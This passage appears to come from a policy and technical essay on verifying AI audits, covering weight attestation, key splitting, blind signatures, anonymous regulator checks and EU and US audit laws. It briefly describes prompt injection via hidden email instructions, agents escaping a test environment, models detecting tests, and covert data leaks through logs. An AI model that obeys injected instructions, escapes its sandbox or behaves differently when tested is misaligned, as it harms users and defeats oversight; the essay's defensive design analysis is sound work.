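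without revealing $W$ or $r$. South and colleagues described verifiable evaluations of this kind in 2024. Nobody could forge the proof by opening up a server, because it doesn't rely on any secret in the hardware.

But the developer has to do the calculation, so it needs the questions. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof therefore keeps the weights secret but not the test. The developer couldn't change the weights after seeing the questions, since $C$ already fixes them, but it could use the questions to train its next model, so the regulator would have to write a new test every time.

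Speed is the other problem. If the method were 1,000 times slower than running the model normally, a test that takes 28 minutes on one graphics processor would take 19 days, and a large model might need years. To save time, the developer could commit to all 300 answers, and the regulator could then request proofs for 30 chosen at random. This would take a tenth of the work, and a developer who had falsified 30 of the 300 answers would still have about a 96% chance of being caught.

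Other cryptographic methods, such as the very slow THOR, keep the question secret from the machine that answers it. *OpenPcc* also cites SPRINT, which adds random noise and splits the calculation among several parties so that none of them sees the data. SPRINT requires the developer to fine-tune the model first, so it has the same drawback as testing a compressed copy.

For now, these methods suit small models or individual disputed answers. Better cryptography would not resolve the questions about the test or the model's use, since even a flawless proof that $W$ scored 12% establishes only its result on that test.

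### What to attest besides the weights

Half of the identity claim can be established today for a model that fits on one graphics processor, because a properly guarded audit machine can produce a signed hash of the weights it tested. The other half requires the same hash from every server that answers customers. The technology for this exists. With PCC, ordinary phones already check servers before sending them anything, and the slowdown on a single processor is small. But no developer yet attests its production weights to outsiders, and no rule requires developers to do so on all their servers.

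The attestation should then cover the whole deployment. The server could compute one hash from the hashes of its parts,

$$D = H(h_W \,\|\, h_A \,\|\, h_T \,\|\, h_S \,\|\, h_F \,\|\, h_C),$$

for the weights, adapters, tokenizer, system prompt and settings, filters, and the code that runs the model and its tools. If $D$ matches the value from the audit, every listed part is the same. If it doesn't, the server should also show the separate hashes, so that the regulator can see whether the developer changed the date in a prompt or removed a filter.

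The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to handle each kind of change. New weights or a new adapter would require at least the short test. The audit can't list every text that customers might write, so it has to cover them by testing the model with hostile instructions. A web search tool can return something new every day without any change to the program, so the regulator may have to settle for attesting which tools the model can reach.

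Filters need a faster procedure. If somebody discovers how to get nerve-agent recipes out of the model, the developer shouldn't have to wait for an audit before blocking them. Because a server can't generally check whether a rewritten filter is stricter than the old one, the developer could leave the audited filter in place and add a second one after it. Measured code would release an answer only if both filters allow it. The second filter could then block more answers but never release one that the audited filter had stopped.

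## Deleting data, barring staff and hiding users: three privacy rules applied to audits

A machine that has just finished an audit holds the developer's weights and the regulator's questions, much as a PCC node holds a user's private text in memory while answering a request. Three of Apple's five requirements limit what can happen to that text: the node keeps nothing afterwards, Apple's staff have no special access, and an attacker can't single out one person's requests. In an audit, the first two would also take away things the regulator needs. The third is most useful for hiding the regulator.

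### How a node forgets

When a PCC node finishes a request, the program that runs the model deletes the request's data. In case a bug prevents this, the node periodically recycles the memory of the programs that handle user data, which clears anything they failed to delete. The node also encrypts whatever it writes to its data volume with a random key. The Secure Enclave picks a new key at every restart without saving the old one, so data from before the restart may still be on the disk, but nobody can decrypt it.

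Discarding the key is the most reliable of these protections because it works even after a software error, but it takes effect only when the node restarts. Until then, users depend on the software to delete their requests because, as Dittmar and colleagues point out, no cryptographic protocol can force a node to delete a request it has decrypted.

Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question-and-answer session for app developers, recommends a similar approach to passwords and keys. If a program needs a secret only briefly, developers should consider destroying the secret after use rather than encrypting it in memory.

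### Agents that have to remember

Deleting everything after each answer works well for summarising a page but is harder for an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a calendar or a search engine. According to ConductAtlas's record, the 2026 Security Guide describes a Multi-Turn Agent that works over a persistent connection "with bounded cross-request state", so some information from one request remains available for the next. The limit could be a number of minutes, an amount of data or the length of the connection.

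The time matters a great deal if someone breaks into a node. If new sessions arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and the node keeps each one's data for a time $W$, the average number of sessions in memory is

$$N = \lambda W.$$

Suppose ten sessions start every minute. An intruder who gets in for a moment will find an average of 0.5 sessions in progress if each lasts three seconds, and 200 if each lasts twenty minutes.

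Google wants its rival service to keep much more user data. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this memory will be stored on Google's servers, so that an assistant can continue a task on another device. The memory has to survive a restart, so Google can't simply discard the encryption keys, and privacy will depend largely on who holds them.

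The cryptographer Matthew Green raised a broader objection on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, the day after Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. He accepts that PCC probably keeps Apple and Google from seeing the data it processes, but he worries about what an agent does with that data. In his example, an agent is arranging a business dinner for six, and its user's messages show that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Sichuan pepper and is having an affair. To find a restaurant, the agent may query a search engine or a more powerful AI model, and the easiest way to get a good answer is to upload all the information it has about the guests. The search company would then learn about Mike's affair even if every PCC node deleted its data perfectly.

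Strangers can exploit an agent too, for example by hiding instructions in an email that tell the agent to send them private files. This is called prompt injection. Green borrows Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. The agent's designers could also tell it to collect data for advertisers or report its user to the police.

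A reader commented on Green's post that Apple's agents can't reach the public internet and get their general knowledge from an index that Apple maintains. The reader gave no sources and wasn't sure how such an agent would book a table. Apple's engineers say they limit what the model may do and have it treat untrusted content as data, not as instructions. The Security Guide also covers private information retrieval, a technique for fetching a record from an outside server without revealing which one. This would help an agent look up a restaurant's opening hours privately, but to book a table it would still have to tell the restaurant the time and party size. So Green's objection seems right for any agent that acts in the outside world.

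Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model with web search could help someone make a weapon. Each search that leaves the audit machine may reveal part of a secret question, and a model with an open connection might also send out other data. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in 2026. The audit machine should therefore have no internet connection during the test, and the model should search a stored copy of the relevant web pages. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, but a large enough copy should be enough for most purposes.

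### What to erase and what to keep

After the test, the audit machine can do what a PCC node does: delete the weights, restart and lose the storage keys. The developer still won't have complete proof that its weights are gone, because the machine can attest that it has restarted with clean software but not that nobody copied the weights beforehand. The developer has to rely on the audit code, the seals and its own observer to rule out copying. It could also ask to destroy the disks, which would cost very little compared with the model.

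The regulator, by contrast, needs some data kept. If the developer challenges the result in court two years later, the regulator will need evidence that the restart would otherwise have erased. The two sides should therefore agree in advance which data leaves the machine before the restart and who keeps it.

| Evidence | Who keeps it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed score, attestation reports, certificates and record of runs | Both sides and a court or public archive | To show what ran and on which weights |
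| Audit code, settings and machine image | Both sides | To repeat the test |
| Questions and marking rules | The regulator | To repeat the test |
| The model's answers, encrypted | The regulator stores the file, and three parties share the key | To settle disputes about the marking |
| Weights | The developer | To repeat the test |

The answers are the most difficult item because they may reveal the questions, contain dangerous instructions and help a competitor imitate the model. Neither side should be able to open them alone, but the developer also shouldn't be able to prevent a court from seeing them. The audit machine can arrange this by splitting the key into three shares. It chooses a random number $a$ and computes

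$$f(x) = k + ax,$$

where $k$ is the key. The regulator gets $f(1)$, the developer $f(2)$ and the court $f(3)$. If $k = 7$ and $a = 3$, the shares are 10, 13 and 16. The regulator and the court can draw a straight line through their two points and read off the key, 7, at $x = 0$. The regulator's 10 alone is useless, since it could also come from a key of 4 and a slope of 6. (Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders, so that a share reveals nothing about the size of the key.)

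The regulator keeps only the hash of the weights, so it has to make sure that the developer doesn't delete the file. During the audit, the machine can choose ten random strings and compute

$$c_i = H(r_i \,\|\, W)$$

for each string $r_i$, where $W$ is the file of weights. The regulator keeps the strings and the results. Once a year it sends the developer one of the strings, and the developer has to return the matching hash, which it can't compute without the weights. The string must come before the weights. If it came after them, the developer could run a common hash function such as SHA-256 over the weights once, save the short intermediate result and delete the file.

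### A server that nobody can log in to

Engineers often repair a server through a remote shell, a program that lets them type commands from another computer. PCC nodes have no remote shell and no tools for interactive debugging. The list of approved code would stop someone with a shell from adding programs, but the shell would still give attackers many ways around the privacy protections, so Apple left it out.

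Apple also restricts what a node can report about itself. Programmers often write error messages that include whatever text caused the error, such as "could not process: my results from the clinic". A PCC node can send out only fixed-format logs and measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance, so an error report might contain just a code and a time.

Even approved data can be sensitive. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) describes the data Selmanaj diverted from a node as linked to the AI requests the node was processing. ConductAtlas's record of the 2026 guide mentions "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities", whereas Apple said in its 2024 announcement that the nodes lacked the tools that debugging requires. The two statements are compatible if the newer features show only approved data. A regulator that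 copied the design would want a complete list of what these features show.

On an audit machine, these rules would stop the auditor from copying the weights and the developer from reading the test. They protect the weights better than the questions, because the weights are so much larger. Suppose malicious code hides four bytes in every log message, perhaps in the last digits of a time, and the machine sends one message a second. A test of 300 questions with 600 bytes each takes up 180,000 bytes, so it would leak in

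$$\frac{180{,}000}{4} = 45{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or 12.5 hours. A file of 1,000 gigabytes would take about 7,900 years. The machine should therefore send no detailed logs during the test, at most a signal that it is running or has failed.

### When the next question depends on the last answer

A locked machine works well for a fixed test but not for an investigation. A model might refuse to explain a dangerous procedure in English but reveal half of it when asked to translate a German textbook. An investigator would then want to try other languages, then other kinds of document, and then look at the model's activations. If both sides have to approve a new program for every step, and each approval takes two days, thirty steps take two months. The developer also learns from each request what the regulator has found.

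The regulator can't avoid this by writing all the questions in advance. If each answer suggests one of ten possible next questions, an investigator who follows a trail for five steps asks five questions. A script that covers every possible trail needs

$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 11{,}111.$$

The two sides would do better to approve a set of tools than a list of questions. The audit program could let the investigator type any question over an encrypted connection, change the system prompt, repeat a question or train a standard probe. The developer would know which tools were available but not how the investigator used them. The program would also limit the total output, say to 10 megabytes. That is more text than a person could read in a month, but only a hundred-thousandth of a 1,000-gigabyte file of weights. The limit would prevent direct copying of the weights but would be less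 effective against someone who used the answers to train an imitation of the model, so the developer might insist on a lower limit.

The regulator could also load a second AI model into the machine to act as the investigator. This model would read each answer, write the next question and release only a short report at the end. Both sides could approve its weights beforehand, though neither would know which questions it would write. No person would see the secret model's answers during the investigation, but the second model might miss something that a chemist would have found odd.

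A third possibility resembles the live nodes in research mode that Apple has promised researchers. The regulator would get full access to an audit machine with an open model, develop its methods there, and run only the finished program on the secret weights. This would work for general methods, but not for investigating a peculiarity that only the secret model has.

Approved tools with an output limit seem the best starting point, because a human investigator can still follow up on unexpected findings. Such tools would have given the people investigating OpenAI's escaped agents far more freedom than seven questions agreed in advance.

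### How PCC hides who is asking

An attacker who could recognise one person's requests might send them all to a server the attacker controls. Apple therefore has to check that a request comes from an eligible device without learning which one.

It does this with blind signatures, which let a signer sign something without seeing it. Suppose Apple's public key consists of the numbers $N$ and $e$, and its private key is $d$. The device creates a token with the hash $t$, picks a random number $r$ and sends

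$$b = t\,r^{e} \bmod N,$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division by $N$. Apple returns $b^d \bmod N$, which equals $t^d r \bmod N$. The device divides out $r$ and is left with $t^d$, a valid signature on its token. With the toy values $N = 33$, $e = 3$, $d = 7$, $t = 5$ and $r = 2$, the device sends 7, Apple returns 28, and the device halves it to get 14. When the device later uses the token, Apple sees 5 and 14. It can check that $14^3$ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, but it has never seen either number before, so it can't tell which device the token belongs to.

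Both the long-lived credential and the one-time tokens carry blind signatures. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Apple added the one-time tokens because a credential used for every request would identify the device. They found that a device's target stock is about 50 one-time tokens, which expire after about 12 hours.

Tokens would achieve little if each request arrived with the user's internet address, so requests go through a relay run by outside companies, including Cloudflare and Fastly. The relay receives the address but can't read the request, and it passes the request to Apple without the address. Dittmar and colleagues note that this works only if Apple and the relay company don't exchange addresses. The text of a request may still identify the user, but only the nodes that process the request can read it.

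The last protection is that only a few nodes can decrypt each request. Apple's load balancer picks nodes that are likely to be free and doesn't know who is asking, so it can't choose a particular node for a particular person. Suppose there are 10,000 nodes, the device encrypts its request for 50 of them at random, and an attacker controls one node. The chance that the attacker can read the request is

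$$\frac{50}{10{,}000} = 0.5\%.$$

The chance grows with use. If someone sends 20 requests a day, or 600 in a month, the attacker can read at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.995^{600}$, or about 95%. But the attacker wouldn't know who sent it unless the text revealed it.

An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could propose the bad node more often. Apple says the selection of nodes is "statistically auditable", so outsiders should be able to detect this. In 1,000 proposals, an ordinary node would appear about five times and would be very unlikely to appear 50 times by chance.

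### One audit machine is an easy target

An audit on a single known machine loses this protection, because an attacker knows where the secrets will be.

Picking the machine at random restores some of the uncertainty. If the parties prepare 20 identical machines and pick one by lot an hour before the start, someone who has tampered with a single machine has a 5% chance that it is the one picked.

Spreading the test over ten machines is less attractive. A break-in at one machine would expose only 30 of the 300 questions, but every machine would need a complete copy of the weights. If each machine has an independent 1% chance of a break-in, the chance that somebody gets the weights rises from 1% to 9.6%. The developer would probably refuse to take on that extra risk to make the regulator's questions somewhat safer.

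### The regulator as an anonymous customer

The same techniques can help the regulator check whether customers get the model it audited. If the developer can't tell a regulator's request from a customer's, it can't give the regulator a special model. The developer could sell blind-signed tokens to everyone, including the regulator, and receive all requests through an independent relay. It would know someone had paid for each request, but not who.

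Suppose 5% of the developer's machines run a different model from the audited one. The chance that 60 random checks include at least one of those machines is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

More generally, if a share $f$ of the machines is different, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-f)},$$

rounded up.

| Share of machines with a different model | Checks needed |
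|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sixty checks are cheap, but the calculation depends on several assumptions.

*Every machine is equally likely to answer a check.* If the different model runs only on servers for one large customer, the regulator's requests may never reach it.

*The checks are independent.* If the regulator sends all 60 over one connection, the same machine may answer every time, so the regulator should use separate connections on different days. The share of different machines also has to stay roughly the same throughout.

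*The developer can't recognise the checks.* Sixty identical questions in one night would be easy to spot, so here too the regulator's questions have to look like a customer's. The model may also detect a test.

*Each check can recognise a different model.* This is the hardest condition to meet. If the servers attest their weights, the regulator can compare the hash, and a server that provides no attestation is itself suspicious. Without attestation, the regulator has to judge from the answers. If a check recognises the wrong model only one time in five, the chance of success with 60 checks falls to $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or about 45%, and the regulator needs 299 checks to get back to 95%.

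The regulator also has to consider false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary machine, an honest developer has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 checks. The regulator can't easily recheck the flagged machine, because a system that hides users and spreads their requests at random doesn't let anyone choose which machine answers. A signed answer with the hash of the weights would avoid this problem.

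The regulator shouldn't use its secret questions for these checks unless the servers are TEEs. Harmless questions are good enough if they reliably produce different answers from different models.

Developers watch their customers' accounts for signs of crime, and anonymous access makes this harder. If a developer can't link requests, it may not notice that one person has spent a week asking how to grow a pathogen. The regulator also needs many other users to hide among. PCC has millions of users, but a specialised model for drug research may have twenty customers, and a new one would attract attention.

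The regulator could avoid much of this by arranging for several of the developer's existing business customers to mix its questions in with their own. The developer would know which business had sent a request, and could still investigate misuse, but wouldn't know which questions came from the regulator. It also wouldn't have to change its systems. The businesses would have to keep the arrangement secret, and the regulator would need enough of them to reach the different regions and types of server that the developer uses.

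## What happens when a check fails

If a PCC node runs software that isn't in Apple's log, the user's device won't send data to that node. Nobody has to investigate, go to court or show that the software was harmful. If Apple put an unlisted program on a tenth of its nodes, those nodes would receive no requests, and Apple would have to fix them or run the service on the rest. An audit of secret weights has no such automatic penalty, because a regulator whose check fails can decline to send the model its own questions, but the developer can still sell the model.

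### Apple at both ends

Apple calls the device's refusal an enforceable guarantee. It works well against a thief, a careless engineer or a dishonest data centre, because none of them can change what millions of phones accept. But it offers less protection against Apple, which writes the checking software, signs the software that nodes may run and keeps the log. When Apple moved part of PCC to Google's servers, it stressed that it "retains complete control over PCC software". That should reassure a user who worries about Google, but the user still has to trust Apple's software on both the device and the server.

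An independent client, made by another organisation to do the same check, would remove part of this dependence. It could also be stricter, for example by accepting only releases that a trusted reviewer has read, or by refusing any release until Apple has published the binaries. Its users might then wait up to 90 days for a new feature, but they would never send data to software that outsiders had no chance to inspect. The program could also run next to Apple's and examine the same attestations. If Apple's client accepted a node that the other one rejected, researchers would know which node to investigate.

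An independent client would still rely on Apple's certificates for the hardware, so it wouldn't catch a false node that Apple had certified. On an iPhone, it would run on Apple's operating system, which controls what any program can see and send. Apple also issues the tokens that every request needs and could refuse to serve a client it hadn't approved. An independent client therefore seems more useful as a check on Apple's client, run on a few researchers' computers, than as a replacement for it on everyone's phone.

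A regulator is in a better position because it can write its own client and run it on its own computer, so its difficulties begin only after a check fails.

### A developer with nothing to lose

Apple built PCC to answer requests, so a node that receives none is useless to Apple. A developer has no similar need for the regulator's test. If the model is likely to do badly, having no score may be the developer's best result. The developer could make the check fail on purpose, for example by leaving a required security update off a machine it hosts, so that the regulator would refuse to send its questions.

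Withholding the test protects the questions, but it pressures the developer only if a missing score has consequences. The regulator can announce that the check failed or refuse to sign a result. To stop the launch, it needs a law that treats a missing score like a bad one.

Customers could do what Apple's phones do and refuse any server that doesn't attest that it is running the audited weights. A bank could write this into its contract and have its software check every connection. This would protect the bank but not the developer's other customers, and it would do little about the most serious risks. In PCC, a user's device checks the server to protect that user's own data. But if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the people at risk are mostly strangers who never use the model, and the amateur would be willing to use an unattested server. Protecting those strangers would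 require a law against serving the model from unattested servers.

Governments can also refuse to buy models that haven't been audited. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examines OpenAI's proposal for how the federal government might regulate frontier AI. It counts third-party audits and a "procurement gate" among the proposal's most important requirements, but objects that they depend on prerequisites the proposal doesn't state. One likely prerequisite is that an official who may buy only audited models can tell whether the model the company delivers is the one the auditor tested. Attestation could provide that evidence.

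### One faulty server or a dangerous model

A failed check doesn't show that anyone cheated. Suppose an honest developer has 1,000 servers, and each has a 0.1% chance on any day of failing because an update arrived late. The chance that at least one fails on a given day is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

A law that banned a model after the first mismatch would shut down this developer within days. It would be better to treat a single mismatched server as PCC does, by cutting off its requests at once, and to give the developer a day or two to explain what the server had been running.

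A dishonest developer could exploit this by moving an unaudited model from server to server, so the regulator could also limit the total number of failures. Over 30 days, the honest developer has 30,000 server-days and should expect about 30 failures. If the law allowed 150 failures, or 0.5% of server-days, the honest developer would almost never exceed the limit by chance, but a developer serving a different model from 5% of its servers would exceed it in three days.

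A bad score from a valid run calls for a different response, because the checks worked and the score is evidence about the model. The regulator may then want to delay the launch, restrict who can use the model or require a filter, and it needs legal authority for each.

### Powers in the European Union

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator such authority. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has doesn't settle whether a company complies with the Act, or to investigate risks on a European scale. A company that refuses access faces fines under Article 101. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

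The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, well beyond the ability to send it questions over the internet. The Commission may inspect and change the state of the system while using it, and its access may match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

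The Commission also chooses any outside experts, though the company can object to an expert. The Commission can find experts through a public call, keep a standing list or appoint members of its scientific panel. It has to consider any contracts each expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

To keep tests secret, the regulation allows the Commission to require the company to switch off any logging that could record the evaluation. It doesn't specify how to confirm that the company has done so. An attested server could help if its measured software and settings left no way to store the questions.

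The same regulation requires electronic signatures on the documents a company submits, but it does not require attestation of the model those documents describe. The Commission could perhaps demand attestation, because each request for access has to specify the technical means, tools and conditions, which could include an attested machine. This is an inference from the wording, and a company might challenge it in court.

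In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act, along with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. A mismatched hash wouldn't be enough, because no rule requires the hashes to match. But the mismatch could help show that the company had described one model to the Commission and deployed another.

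### American laws and promises

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an auditor once a year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's requirements for its framework, a published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't have to find out independently whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

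The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the final law, shows how this might work. It would cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. The developer's plan would have to describe how it protects unreleased weights, so the auditor would examine those protections without necessarily seeing the weights. The auditor could see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on the premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result.

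Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Even the smallest company covered, with revenue of $500 million a year, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a first penalty would cost it less than a day's revenue. A developer could easily decide that a launch was worth more than the penalty.

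The engrossed version has a stronger means of enforcement. From 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. Legislators could require that statement to include the hash of the deployed weights, though the bill doesn't propose this. The bill also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a signed hash could help prove that a company had lied about which model it tested.

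California's governor approved two audit laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to use one of these organisations. Applicants must tell the agency which technologies and methods they propose to use, so an auditor could offer attestation.

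The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. An auditor that sent its questions to the developer's ordinary servers should therefore have to disclose that it couldn't confirm which weights produced the answers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that the two laws lay the groundwork for later requirements.

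At the federal level, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company will run internal controls, have its own team check them, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

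Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff may hear about problems that no automated test would find. But working there isn't enough to tell them which weights file thousands of servers have loaded.

| | Does it reach the weights? | Who chooses the auditor? | Technical proof required | If the developer refuses or fails |
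|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission asks | The Commission | None for the model | Fines; in urgent cases, the model can stay off the market |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not expressly; the audit is about the safety plan | The developer, under independence rules | None | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | No right of access | The developer, if it wants an audit | None | Nothing, since the audit is optional |
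| California AB 1405 | No right of access | The developer, from a state register | None, but the report must list gaps | The law's sanctions fall on auditors |
| White House accord | Not mentioned | The company | None | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Up to each company | Up to each company | None announced | No legal penalty |

The Commission can therefore demand a model's weights, but it would have no proof that those are the weights customers use. An American developer could offer that proof, although no law would reward it for doing so.

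### Who gains power from a verified audit

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue for audits in which both sides can keep their secrets. Such an audit also restrains the regulator, which can't lose or misuse the model's weights if it receives only a score. But the regulator may learn too little from a score. A developer could offer an attested test and then argue that the Commission no longer needs the broader access its regulation allows. The regulator could begin with the attested test and demand more access if it gives reasons. This would fit the EU's requirement that access be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

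Verified audits would do less to prevent a government from seizing weights. A government with a court order, or soldiers, can take them from the developer's own servers without needing the audit machine. The audit only removes one excuse for collecting the weights and makes it harder for an official to copy them secretly. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, the proposal with the procurement gate, says that the federal government has secure computing environments no private company can replicate. That is a reason to hold audits there, but the weights would then be on a machine the government controls. The developer would have good reason to insist on joint custody, even if it trusted the current government.

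A verified audit could also give a narrow test too much authority. After signing the accord, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that its controls and audits should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended". An auditor who confirms that a company's controls work has shown less than that. A cryptographic signature could make the result look even more conclusive, although a matching hash supports only part of the case that a model is safe.

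Lawmakers have considered giving developers legal protection for this kind of compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, proposed shielding developers from liability for critical harms they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. An earlier draft of California's SB 813 might also have shielded developers of certified models, according to an unsigned summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final law, by contrast, an audit under the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from a model.

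A court should be able to give an attested score full weight as evidence of what the test measured and no weight on other questions. The signed record could help by stating what the auditor didn't test and when the result expires.

If a model can't launch without a score, whoever approves the audit code also gains power over the market. This concern is an inference from the design and doesn't come from any of the laws or proposals above. Suppose the approved program runs only on chips from two vendors. A new company with a different chip might have to wait eight months for approval while its competitors sold their models, even if the approving body didn't intend to hurt it. Established companies could also write the rules to suit themselves. Under the accord, the signatories, which are among the largest companies in the industry, will meet to set standards and best practices. California's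 working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, which should make it harder for one company to dominate.

The law could limit this power by requiring the approving body to publish its criteria, decide within a fixed time and accept any program that meets them. A rejected company should be able to appeal to a court. Thresholds like those in Illinois would also exempt small developers, but their models would go unaudited.

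Under the procedure Trask and colleagues propose, the machine runs only code that both sides have approved, so the developer could object to one test after another until the launch date had passed. A court or technical panel would have to decide quickly whether an objection concerned a real risk to the weights or just a test the developer wanted to avoid. In Europe, the rule against technical limits that seriously impede an evaluation might support such a decision.

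A regulator could also abuse the process by choosing an absurd test to block a company it disliked. The audit log would stop the regulator from later substituting a fairer-looking test, so a judge could read the original test in private and ask an independent expert whether it measured anything dangerous.
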